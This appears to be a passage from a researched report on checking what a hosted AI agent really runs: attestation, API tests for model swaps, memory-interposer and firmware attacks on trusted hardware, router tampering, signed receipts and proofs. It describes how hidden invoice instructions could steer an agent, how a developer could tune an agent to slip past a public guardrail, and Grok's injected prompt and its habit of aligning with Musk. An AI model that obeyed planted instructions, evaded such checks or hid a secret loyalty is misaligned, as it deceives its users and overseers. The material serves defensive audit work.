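Since Apple does not build this hardware, it added two safeguards. It keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service, so that a machine added without authorisation should be detectable. For every component that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* notes that an attacker who had compromised only Intel, only NVIDIA or only Google could not forge the whole chain.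 This partly answers the complaint about attestation keys, but only for the servers at Google. In its own data centres, Apple still makes the chips and certifies their keys.

*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Google and Apple developed open-source host software, which outsiders can inspect. Apple called the arrangement a preview and said its protections would reach full strength gradually over the summer, so people who used it in the first weeks had less protection than the full design provides.

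The service has also grown beyond single questions. ConductAtlas recorded the contents list of a later edition of Apple's security guide, which includes an agent that keeps a limited amount of information between requests and settings that Apple can change while a server is running. An inspector would need to know what those settings can do, because changing them might alter the agent's behaviour without a new release in the log. An inspector could start with the guide's appendix on the programs that read the settings.

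#### Visibility without a veto

Apple alone decides which software its devices trust, whether that software runs on Apple's machines or Google's. A user who dislikes a new release can only stop using the service, because a phone has no setting for staying on an earlier version. At a conference in June 2026, Apple's security chief Ivan Krstić presented a scale for cloud AI, from level 0 (ordinary services) to level 3 (protection against hardware tampering as well). Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) describes the highest level without mentioning the user's consent to updates. The log would help to expose a harmful release, but the release could receive the user's data before then.

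### Testing a model through its API

Most closed models come with no log. People use them through an API, an interface through which programs send requests and receive text. A provider could choose to supply a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced each answer. Without the provider's help, a user can still run a statistical test.

Such a test starts from the null hypothesis that the model has not changed, and rejects it if the answers differ by more than chance would explain. It can report a change that did not happen (a false alarm) or miss a real one. Its power is the probability that it detects a real change.

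#### Comparing a model with its own past

Chauvin and colleagues designed a test that compares a model's answers with its earlier ones, so it needs no access to the weights. A language model gives every possible next token a score. At temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness, the service should always pick the token with the highest score. For some prompts, two tokens are practically tied for the highest score, and rounding and small hardware variations decide between them, so the first token of the answer differs from run to run. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, and then the same token appears every time.

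The tester sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those whose answers begin with different words. This step took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the services tested. The tester then records 50 answers to each of five of these prompts. To check for changes later, the tester requests three new answers to each of the five, 15 in all.

In the simplest version, with a single prompt, the test reports a change if a word appears in one set of answers but not in the other. If $k$ words are tied, and the tester has $n_1$ old answers and $n_2$ new ones, the probability of a false alarm is at most

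$$\frac{(k-1)^{n_1}}{k^{\,n_1-1}} + \frac{(k-1)^{n_2}}{k^{\,n_2-1}}.$$

With two tied words, 50 old answers and three new ones, this is 25%, because three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. Ten new answers would reduce it to 0.2%. Chauvin and colleagues found it more efficient to use several prompts and average the differences.

In tests on nine small open models altered by retraining, deleting weights or adding noise, the method reached an AUROC of 0.9, meaning it gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one 90% of the time. The best competing method that also used only text reached 0.61 at the same cost. The method still reached 0.87 when a model had been retrained for only one step. Hourly checks for a year would cost about \$2.20 at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

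Frequent checks also produce frequent false alarms. Hourly checks with a test that wrongly reports a change 1% of the time would produce about 88 false alarms a year. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days, they therefore counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. They found eight. If services kept changing at that rate, only about 7% would go a whole year without a change. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of the eight shifts, which occurred when the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

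These were cheap services, so the result may not hold for the most expensive closed models. The method also failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester could not see the first word. The controlled experiments did not include changes to the system prompt.

#### Comparing a host with the published weights

Someone who uses an open-weight model through a host may want to check whether the host runs the model it advertises. A dishonest host might send only one request in ten to a cheaper model. An honest host may use a different temperature from the tester's or penalise repeated words. The null hypothesis therefore has to cover every honest way of running the model, because a test that compares the host with only one of them may wrongly flag an honest host.

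Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, deal with this by running the advertised model locally and measuring how surprising it finds each answer. If $s_t$ is the surprise at the $t$-th token, $H_t$ the surprise one would expect on average and $\sigma_t^2$ its variance, the answer's score is

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

An honest change in settings shifts the scores of all answers together, so the testers first choose the temperature that best centres the scores. They then count the answers that still score above 3. A few such answers are normal, and the testers simulate 16 to 19 honest configurations to decide how many to allow.

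They tested the method on 26 apparently honest services that offered Qwen3.8-27B or a Gemma model. With 200 requests, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for any of them. The chance of catching a host that secretly replaced 10% of answers depended heavily on the replacement. For Qwen3.8-27B it was:

| Replacement | Answers | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 100% | 100% |
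| Qwen3.6-27B from another host | Short | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from another host | Long | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | Long | 0% | 0% |

An audit for model substitution costs less than 16 cents in API fees and takes a few minutes on a graphics processor. If the audit finds no substitution, that is good evidence that the provider hasn't swapped in a model from another family, but weak evidence that it hasn't swapped in the previous version of the same model.

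One service disclosed that it adds its own system prompt. The test flagged this service in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones. These flags are false alarms for someone looking for a substituted model, but the user of a personal agent would also want to know about an added prompt.

Providers might also recognise a test and send it to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore aims to use prompts that look like ordinary traffic. Its test ranks each answer among answers that the tester generates locally. Mei and colleagues recalibrated this test to tolerate many honest configurations, and in their comparison it never caught a 10% replacement with 200 requests. The original may do better when there is only one known honest configuration. The very short prompts that Chauvin and colleagues use cost little but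 would be easy to recognise.

#### Testing the behaviour that matters

These tests can reveal that a model has changed, but the change may be harmless. A user of the bill-paying agent can also repeat a fixed set of realistic tasks after each suspected update. Suppose the agent chose a processor with a fee for 2 of 200 test bills before the update and for 12 of the same 200 afterwards. If the update made no difference, each of the 14 fee payments was equally likely to come before or after it, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1.3% of the time. Such a result is a good reason to stop automatic payments and investigate, whether or not the provider has announced anything.

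### Who decides when the agent changes

Providers have good reasons to update quickly. Researchers have extracted encryption keys from older versions of AMD's security firmware, so a user who kept an old version could lose the TEE's protection altogether. WhatsApp's client enforces a minimum patch level for this reason. Quick changes can also limit harmful behaviour. If every ChatGPT user had needed to approve OpenAI's prompt change that Sunday night, many would have kept the flattering model for days. But OpenAI had used the same ability to change everyone's model at once when it released the flattering model on the Friday.

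As a compromise, developers who use an API can often pin a model, requesting a dated version instead of the latest one. This protects them from planned updates until the provider retires that version. But a version name alone doesn't establish which model is running or whether it is running correctly, so it needs support from attestation or testing. Together AI's customers kept requesting the old Mistral model by name after the company had redirected the name, and Anthropic's faults in 2025 affected people who were requesting the right model.

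A notice period would give testers time to compare the old and new versions. If Apple published each binary on the day of the log entry and devices waited two weeks before accepting it, outsiders could examine the software before it handled anyone's data. But attackers could also compare the versions, find the security hole that the new one closes, and exploit it during the wait. Urgent fixes therefore need a faster route, and providers might also use it for ordinary changes. Some software carries a security version number that rises when an update fixes a vulnerability. A client could accept those updates at once and delay the rest, provided that someone later checks the source code to confirm that each urgent update contained only the fix.

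Users could also approve upgrades themselves, as Cohere's customers can by reviewing each list of measurements. Most could not judge a new release of serving software, but they could choose an auditor and have the client require that auditor's signature. Until the auditor signs, the bill-paying agent could run the new version with permission only to read invoices and prepare payments, and the user would confirm each payment before it is made.

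## Judging how far the hardware can be trusted

An auditor may have approved the bill-paying agent's server software, but the user's device has only a report signed by a chip as evidence that the server is running it. Anyone who obtains the signing key can forge a report listing the approved software and send it from a machine that copies every email.

### Who could misuse the signing key

The chip maker could produce a false report without breaking into anything. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), a design for proving who manages a machine, notes that the maker knows either the key or the secret from which the chip derives it. A false report is useful only to someone who also controls the server or the connection to it, so a dishonest chip maker would need the host's help or a way to redirect the user's traffic.

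The host does not know the key, but it has the chip in its building and can open the server, as can a technician or contractor with access to the rack. Someone in the supply chain could also tamper with the machine before it reaches the data centre.

### What researchers extracted through the memory

The processor encrypts a TEE's data before sending it to the memory modules. Someone can fit a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot on the motherboard to watch or alter the traffic. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that earlier research put the cost of such equipment at about \$170,000. Three attacks disclosed in autumn 2025 needed equipment costing about \$1,000 or less.

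All three take advantage of a compromise in the encryption. A server chip may have to encrypt a terabyte of memory at full speed, so Intel and AMD use a deterministic method:

$$C = E_K(a, P),$$

where $P$ is the data, $a$ the address in memory, $K$ the key and $C$ the encrypted result. The same data at the same address always give the same $C$. An observer who gets the processor to write known values can record the encrypted versions and later recognise pieces of a secret. In their usual settings, these chips also have no way to check that the data they read back are the latest they wrote. Intel's older design for personal computers avoided the repetition but could protect only 512 MB.

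| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | About \$1,000 | The key that signs reports for Intel's SGX |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under \$50 | The contents of protected SGX memory; false attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under \$1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from a program inside an AMD TEE |
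| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | \$159 | The contents of another customer's TEE and false attestation on Intel's TDX |

Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are trusted execution environments. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* compares WireTap, which only observes memory traffic, with Battering RAM, which redirects it so that the processor reads data from the wrong place. The Belgian university KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, says Intel and AMD had already released software fixes for the team's earlier attack, BadRAM. Battering RAM still worked because the weakness is in the hardware.

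An attacker has to open the server to use any of these devices. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) relays an estimate that the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes. The attack also requires control of the operating system, which would be a serious obstacle for a burglar, but the host already has that control.

TEE.fail matters most for a personal agent. Chuang and colleagues took signing keys from Intel machines with fully trusted, up-to-date status, then could sign reports for software running with no protection. A careful client that rejects reports from machines with outdated firmware would still accept these. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running work on an unprotected graphics processor (GPU), by presenting a report from a GPU in another computer. The main processor's report is supposed to tie that processor to its GPU, so anyone who can forge it can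 attach any genuine GPU report. One of the applications they broke this way was a language-model front end built with Phala's software.

Stealing a key does far more damage than reading one server's memory. If the agent's host had 1,000 servers, it would need an interposer in each to read all their memory. But if it opened one server and extracted the key, it could forge attestation for the other 999 and run them unprotected. Keysight calls this "Break Once, Run Everywhere". Each key belongs to a single chip, but a client can't tell which keys have leaked.

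*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that these attacks had become cheaper and harder to spot. Earlier devices for DDR5 memory were bulky and slowed the memory down, which someone might notice. The new one runs at full speed and can be installed in minutes during a single visit. It drops chosen writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. On Intel's TDX, the researchers used it to switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, succeeding about half the time, and read the machine's memory while its attestation status stayed the same. They also made a virtual machine with a backdoor report the measurement of a legitimate one.

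Intel had recommended a stronger setting, cryptographic integrity, as additional protection against Battering RAM. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, this setting would protect other customers' virtual machines from DDRop but would not stop the forged measurement. The forgery alone would deceive the bill-paying agent's user, whose device would send the mail to the machine with the backdoor. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD's chips is more limited and that a simple software patch is not feasible.

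### The chip makers' reply

Intel and AMD say physical attacks are outside the threat model, the list of attacks a product is meant to resist. Intel's notice on WireTap and Battering RAM cites a 2021 publication that stated this limit, and says the company does not plan to add the attacks to the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations.

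This is a reasonable answer for a bank that worries about hackers or other tenants but trusts the cloud company it rents servers from. But for the user of a personal agent, the host is one of the parties they want protection from, and it can open the server whenever it likes. Schneier makes the same objection, writing that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to guard against.

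The chip makers published the limit years before the attacks, so the fault lies more with services that promise nobody, not even the company itself, can read the data. On current server chips, that promise holds only if nobody has tampered with the machines. Chuang and colleagues conclude that users of TEEs must make sure they trust their cloud company.

### Proving who manages a machine

A client can at least check whose building the machine is in. In Sakurai's design, the company that manages a server signs a certificate for the chip's unique identifier. The client performs the usual attestation and then compares the identifier in the chip's report with the one in the certificate. A report forged with a stolen key still carries the identifier of the chip the key came from, so the client will reject it unless the company has certified that chip. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds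 on Intel machines. It also works with AMD's chips and, in emulation, with Arm's.

Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD offers special signing keys to cloud companies. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) instead ties the TEE to a separate security module in the server, and the cloud company vouches for that module. Sakurai objects that this takes 300 to 550 milliseconds, which hardly matters to an agent that attests once per session. Sakurai's stronger objection is that the module is one more component that an attacker can break.

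These certificates stop a stranger from passing off a machine at home as one in Google's data centre, but they don't protect against Google itself. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the signing company's machines. The certificates are therefore most useful when the provider rents machines from a separate host and the user distrusts only the provider.

They may also help with a weakness in the connection itself. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestation to the encryption that websites use. An attacker could divert a connection so that the client checked a legitimate server but encrypted its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented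 this. Meta's system for WhatsApp was among those affected. Bodea and colleagues proved that their exchange resists such attacks, but their proof assumes sound hardware. Sakurai suggests checking the chip's identifier as a partial remedy.

### Attacks that need only software

Two attacks from 2026 fall within the chip makers' threat model, because a host could carry them out without physical access to the server. In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explains that the motherboard's firmware, which the host controls, can skip the start-up step that locks how memory traffic is routed. The host could then read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports, and the attack succeeded every time. AMD released firmware updates,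 so a client can protect its user by refusing to connect to machines that report an older version.

That defence depends on the machine reporting its version truthfully. AMD tries to guarantee this by giving each firmware version a different signing key. A secret root seed $s_{255}$ sits in the chip, and hashing it repeatedly gives the seed for each version $v$. In simplified form,

$$s_v = H^{255-v}(s_{255}),$$

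where $H^n$ means applying the hash function $n$ times. Version 20 receives the result of 235 hashes and version 21 the result of 234. To get from the seed for version 20 to the one for version 21, an attacker would have to reverse a hash, which is infeasible. A host that breaks into old firmware therefore cannot sign as new firmware. But anyone with the root seed can compute the keys for every version.

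Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They ran their own code on old firmware through a flaw AMD disclosed in 2021, then found that AMD had protected the chip's stored secrets against reading but not properly against writing. They needed no physical access. A host with such a processor could leave Fabricked unpatched and still sign a report that the patch is installed. Shen and Qin demonstrated the extraction only on Milan, so a cautious client could refuse that generation and continue to use newer ones.

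### What encrypted traffic gives away

Even a sound TEE has to send its answers over a network. Many services send a reply word by word as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each piece. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky showed in *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024) that an eavesdropper could use the sizes to accurately reconstruct 29% of an assistant's replies and infer the topic of 55%.

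*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, Microsoft, 2025) tested 28 models by training classifiers to identify conversations on a sensitive subject, such as money laundering, from encrypted traffic alone. For many models, when only one conversation in 10,000 was on the subject, the classifier caught 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms. A person who asks one question would probably go undetected. But an agent may send many requests about the same matter, and if each of 20 requests had an independent 10% chance of detection, an eavesdropper would catch at least one 88% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{20}$).

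OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral responded by adding random text of varying length to each piece of a reply. McDonald and Bar Or also tested sending several words at a time and inserting dummy packets. Each measure made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. An agent that works in the background has a simpler defence. Nobody is waiting to read along, so it can ask for the whole reply at once, padded to a standard length. The host could still see when the agent was active and how many requests it made.

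### Comparing TEEs with the alternatives

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, objects to treating TEEs as a substitute for end-to-end encryption, in which only the participants' devices can decrypt a message. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) note in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that users of Signal or WhatsApp expect a conversation to stay private to the people in it. End-to-end encryption helps to provide mathematical guarantees that the company running the messenger cannot read messages. Portnoy and Klosowski worry less about AI features that run entirely on the phone than about those that need a server. Server features require the text to be readable on a company's machine, and a TEE replaces the mathematical guarantee with confidence in that machine.

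dkg, in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a post introducing an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, reaches a similar conclusion about WhatsApp. It calls the foundations of confidential cloud computing shaky, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta, and recommends running any AI locally. The hardware attacks support this view. To read an end-to-end encrypted message, Meta would have to defeat the encryption or tamper with a participant's app or phone. To read the same message in a TEE, it could tamper with a server it already controls.

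The case for TEEs rests on a comparison with ordinary hosting, where an administrator or a successful hacker may be able to copy the readable text. Schneier explains that a TEE separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the person whose data it processes. According to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), WhatsApp's design shuts out even Meta's own administrators. An employee who could once have searched a database of prompts would now need a flaw in the system or access to the hardware. This is a large improvement, though a determined host could still get through.

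The right comparison depends on what the agent reads. An electricity bill usually arrives by ordinary email, which the mail service can already read, so processing it in a TEE adds little risk. But a friend's Signal message has never been readable on any company's server, so an agent that sends it to a TEE replaces a stronger protection with a weaker one for both the user and the friend.

### Questions to ask about a service

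An expert choosing a service for the bill-paying agent should first find out who owns the machines. If the provider owns them, the same company can write the software and physically open the servers. If the provider rents them, it needs the host's cooperation to tamper with the hardware. Business Standard's *Apple AI now runs on Google, Nvidia tech* (2026) describes a mixed case. Apple's new Siri can search a user's emails and act across apps. Apple controls the service, but Google has physical access to the servers it hosts for Apple. Google also helped build the models, so the two companies are not fully independent.

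Trust in the hardware also depends on how many independent roots of trust an attacker would have to defeat, which can be fewer than the number of chip makers involved. The system that Chuang and colleagues broke used both Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation, but one stolen Intel key was enough to break it. Apple's requirement of two independent roots for its servers at Google is stronger because it applies to each component that could leak data.

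The expert should also ask who can revoke a stolen key and how quickly clients will stop accepting it. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, vulnerable machines kept their trusted status for months after researchers disclosed two flaws in 2022. Sakurai's design lets the company that manages a machine withdraw the machine's certificate without waiting for the chip maker. But revocation works only after someone reports the theft, which a host that has secretly extracted a key from its own server will not do.

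A final risk is that the host could single out one user. WhatsApp's system uses anonymous credentials and, as Meta explains, gets its encryption keys from an outside company's network, which makes it harder to give one person a special key. Like Apple's untargeted routing, these measures help against an attacker who controls a few servers, but not against a host that can forge reports for all of them. They also don't hide a user whose agent keeps its memory on the server under an account name, because the server has to identify the account to load its memory.

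## Finding out which instructions the agent receives

An auditor who has approved a release still needs to know what text reaches the model while it works. In a hosted agent, someone other than the user can add or change text at four points:

| Point | Who can use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The agent's builder or the model's developer | A line tells the agent to prefer a partner's payment processor |
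| Router between the user and the model | The company that runs the router | The router changes the account number in a payment |
| Text that tools return | Anyone who can email the user or publish a web page | An invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay at once |
| Filter on the answer | The provider or a company in between | The filter deletes the sentence that mentions a free bank transfer |

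A router lets a program reach several model providers through one address and one account. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the user's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a second one to the provider, so the router holds the whole exchange as readable text. Its operator can collect passwords or rewrite the actions the model requests. The operator can also wait for a particular keyword before interfering, so that an auditor's test messages pass through unchanged.

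Companies that relay messages also change them for ordinary reasons. According to Guan (2026), in *AEX*, they fill in default settings, rewrite prompts, insert policy instructions and remove parts of answers. Guan cites an audit of unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. About 46% of the services tested failed a check of which model was answering.

### How the Grok incidents came to light

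On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, spent several hours telling people about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users noticed because the claims had nothing to do with their questions. Two days later, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, made early on the 14th, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). IT-Online quotes xAI's statement that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change got around xAI's review process, and that xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

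xAI did not disclose who had changed the prompt or what the new text said. Grok gave its own account, in which the prompt told it to accept the claim as real and to bring it up even when the question was unrelated. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that Grok is not a reliable reporter, because language models make things up. Asking an agent to recite its instructions can give an investigator a lead, but the agent may invent the answer or follow an instruction to conceal them.

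In July 2025, Grok 4 users saw in its displayed search steps that it looked up Musk's posts before answering some contested political questions. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes matching behavior in an unnamed model that systematically consulted one person's views. xAI explained that when someone asked Grok what it thought, the model looked for the company's or Musk's position to align itself with them. If that explanation is right, nobody had written an instruction to do this, and reading the system prompt would not have revealed the behavior.

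Both incidents became known because users saw something odd in the answers or in the steps that led to them. The bill-paying agent's user might see nothing odd if the agent did not display its steps.

### Published prompts and specifications

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to let the public comment on every change. Publication lets outsiders look for lines that favour someone and compare the agent's behaviour with the published text. A company that published a false prompt would also risk an employee leaking the real one.

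A published prompt is only the company's statement of what the agent receives, because the server does not have to load the text on GitHub. If an employee can change the running prompt without review, the agent may receive different instructions while the published copy stays the same, and the company might not know. A model specification is even weaker evidence, because it describes which instructions a business may give, not which ones a particular agent receives.

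Outsiders can test for discrepancies, but a test like Mei and colleagues' does not reveal what an added prompt contains.

### Signed receipts

A digital signature can tie a company to a particular exchange. In AEX, Guan's design, the company that answers a request adds a signed receipt to its reply. The receipt contains a hash of the request and a hash of the answer. In simplified form, the request's hash is

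$$c = H(b,\; R_b,\; n),$$

where $b$ is the user's choice of which parts of the request to protect, $R_b$ those parts, and $n$ a random number from the user, which makes it harder for others to guess the request from its hash.

Suppose the agent's program asks a model how to pay a bill, and a router inserts a line that favours one payment processor. The provider signs the hash of the request it received. The user's software computes the hash of the request it sent, finds a mismatch and rejects the answer. The user can also have the hash record that a field was left out, so that a router cannot add instructions there undetected. When an answer arrives in pieces, each hash covers the one before it, which exposes a router that removes, reorders or cuts off pieces.

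Some users will want to let a trusted company rewrite their requests. That company then signs its own receipt, linking the hash of the old request to the hash of the new one. The user learns who changed the request, but cannot read the new text from its hash.

Receipts do not expose a provider that adds instructions of its own. The provider can sign the user's request as it arrived, place a hidden prompt in front of it, and sign the answer, and every hash will still match. Guan acknowledges that AEX does not prove that no hidden prompt exists or that the signer is honest. The receipt is still useful in a dispute, because the provider cannot later deny having given that answer to that request. But the user can check the receipt only after sending the data, which a dishonest router will already have read.

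### Attested wrappers around a private agent

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can show that certain code ran, so the user does not have to rely only on a company's signature. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a TEE to run a public program around a private agent. The program contains a guardrail, which checks what the agent says or does against a set of rules.

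The developer loads the public program into the TEE, and the hardware measures it. The program then loads the private agent, including its system prompt, which the measurement does not cover. All the agent's input and output pass through the public program. For each reply, the hardware signs a report that contains the program's measurement and a hash of the user's message and the reply. The user never sees the prompt, but can compare the measurement with that of the published code to confirm that the guardrail handled the reply.

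Jin and colleagues tested the design with agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. When they altered the guardrail, the report or the reply, the user's check detected the change every time. Writing replies and running the guardrail took 25% to 38% longer than without a TEE. The larger rented computer cost \$0.192 an hour instead of \$0.0104, or about \$138 a month instead of \$7.50 for an agent that runs day and night.

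A guardrail can let harmful replies through even when it runs exactly as published. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails Jin and colleagues used, detected only 54% of the unsafe examples. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also test the private agent against it and adjust the agent until it gets past. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising their method as proof of safety.

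Exact rules are harder to get around than a model's judgement of what is safe. A public program around the bill-paying agent could refuse any payment with a fee that the user had not approved. But it would have to get the fee directly from the payment service, because an agent that favoured one processor might misreport it.

The model may also run outside the TEE. In these tests, the agent sent its requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 over the internet. The public code shows which service the agent contacts, but the proof does not cover anything that OpenAI, or a router on the way, adds to the request.

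### Attested routers

Xie and colleagues designed AEGIS to stop the router from interfering. They put only the part that handles messages into a TEE and leave billing and account management outside. A small program on the user's computer checks the TEE's attestation before sending anything. The code in the TEE passes the request to the model's provider and returns the answer, both unchanged. It contains a fixed list of permitted destinations, so the router's operator cannot send the text elsewhere. The operator handles only encrypted data, and the connection fails if anyone alters it.

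Xie and colleagues tried four kinds of attack, all of which succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. The whole AEGIS router added about 6 milliseconds to a small request, which is negligible when the model takes about a second to answer.

The protected code is only 851 lines long, so an expert could read all of it. Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in a small sample to see whether two AI coding tools could do the review. One found eight and the other all ten. This is encouraging, but the testers wrote both the code and the faults, and a dishonest author might hide a fault more carefully.

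AEGIS assumes that the provider at the other end is honest. The router's operator still chooses which account and which permitted provider to use, and can see the size and timing of messages. The design does not cover routers that select which model will answer, like the one in ChatGPT. Because an attested router passes everything on unchanged, it will also deliver an invoice that contains a hidden instruction. The user can defend against this by limiting what the agent may do after reading the invoice.

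### Proving an answer without revealing the prompt

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) applies this to a hosted model, proving roughly that a model with certain secret weights, given a certain secret prompt and the user's request, produced the reply. Checking the proof requires no trust in the provider or in a chip maker.

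The provider first publishes an identifier,

$$I = H(s,\; C_{\text{proof}},\; C_{\text{weights}},\; C_{\text{prompt}}),$$

where $s$ is a secret random number, $C_{\text{weights}}$ commits the provider to the weights it runs, $C_{\text{proof}}$ to the same weights in a form suited to proofs, and $C_{\text{prompt}}$ to the hidden prompt and some related settings. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. Others cannot read the contents, and the provider cannot change them later without changing the identifier. The rest of the process has four steps:

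1. The server answers the request as usual, while extra software records the intermediate results.
2. When the reply is complete, the provider commits to this record. A hash of the commitment, the request and the reply determines which parts of the computation to check.
3. The provider proves that those parts are correct, within the limits of normal rounding. Every proof also checks the whole hidden prompt against the identifier.
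4. The user's software checks the proof on an ordinary processor.

#### Why a few hundred checks are enough

Checking every step would take too much work, so the proof uses a random sample. If a fraction $\sigma$ of the computation is bad, one random check misses the bad part with probability $1-\sigma$, and $k$ checks all miss it with probability $(1-\sigma)^k$. When half the computation is bad, 105 checks all miss it with probability $2^{-105}$.

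A dishonest provider can try again, because changing a random number in its commitment produces a new set of checks. Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts over the life of the service. The chance that any of them succeeds is then at most

$$2^{64} \times 2^{-105} = 2^{-41},$$

or about one in 2.2 trillion. Song's target for the whole system is $2^{-40}$, which leaves an equal allowance for other kinds of failure.

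The system runs three groups of 105 checks, one each for reading the input, computing the reply and choosing its words. A single group covering all three would leave a loophole. If a mailbox took up 10,000 tokens and the reply 500, the reply would account for about 5% of the computation. The provider could then produce the whole reply with a cheaper model while replacing far less than half of the computation.

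Catching smaller amounts of cheating takes more checks:

| Bad share at which the guarantee begins | Checks per group | Checks in all | Approximate proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

#### How long the proofs take

Song measured complete proofs on two small Qwen models:

| Model and version of the system | Checks | Time to make the proof | Time to check it |
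|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, first version | 315 | 65 minutes | 12.0 seconds |
| 0.6 billion parameters, newer version | 153 | 9.5 minutes | 10.8 seconds |
| 4 billion parameters, newer version | 6 | 4.6 minutes | 7.2 seconds |

The first proof took about 1,000 times as long as generating the reply, which took the model under four seconds. The newer version, run on a larger graphics processor, took about 103 times as long as generating the reply. It also gives a weaker guarantee, with a failure chance of about one in a million over $2^{30}$ attempts, and it needs someone outside the company to supply a random number after the provider has committed to the reply. Song has not yet finished proving that this version keeps the prompt and weights secret. The six checks on the larger model show that the software works at that size, but they give little protection against cheating.

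Song suggests proving 1% of replies, chosen after the provider has committed to all of them, so that the proofs cost no more than running the model. An agent that sends 20 requests a day would then receive about 73 proofs a year. A provider that used the wrong prompt for every request would have a 95% chance of being caught within 15 days ($1 - 0.99^{300}$), but one that did so only for a single payment would have a 99% chance of going undetected.

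Some methods need less computation but suit other situations. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that adds about 1% to the provider's computing time, but whoever performs the check receives the model, so it does not suit models with closed weights.

#### What the proof tolerates

Song acknowledges that the system tolerates cheating below the threshold. At the standard setting, a provider could replace just under half the words of every reply and still produce valid proofs. Song chose this setting to catch providers who save money, for example by using a smaller model, and such cheating usually affects most of the computation.

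A provider could steer a payment by changing one token in a 200-token reply, so that the agent names a different payment processor. All 105 checks on the choice of words would miss that token 59% of the time ($0.995^{105}$). If a check caught the change, the provider could draw a new set of checks, and it would need fewer than two attempts on average to avoid detection. The newer version prevents such retries but makes only 51 checks of this kind, so it would miss the token 77% of the time. The public rule against unapproved fees would protect the user better here, because every payment is checked against it.

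Song also excludes whether tools return true information and whether the model itself reasons less than it should. On long inputs, a provider could skip attention calculations that hardly affect the result. If it knew exactly which ones to skip, it could avoid 33% to 37% of the computation on a 32,768-token input without detection. This would cheat the user of computing time they paid for but barely change the answer.

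Changing the hidden prompt undetected is harder, because every proof checks the whole prompt. In one of Song's tests, the software accepted an honest proof and rejected all 13 attempts to cheat, including one with an altered prompt.

### A committed prompt can still favour someone else

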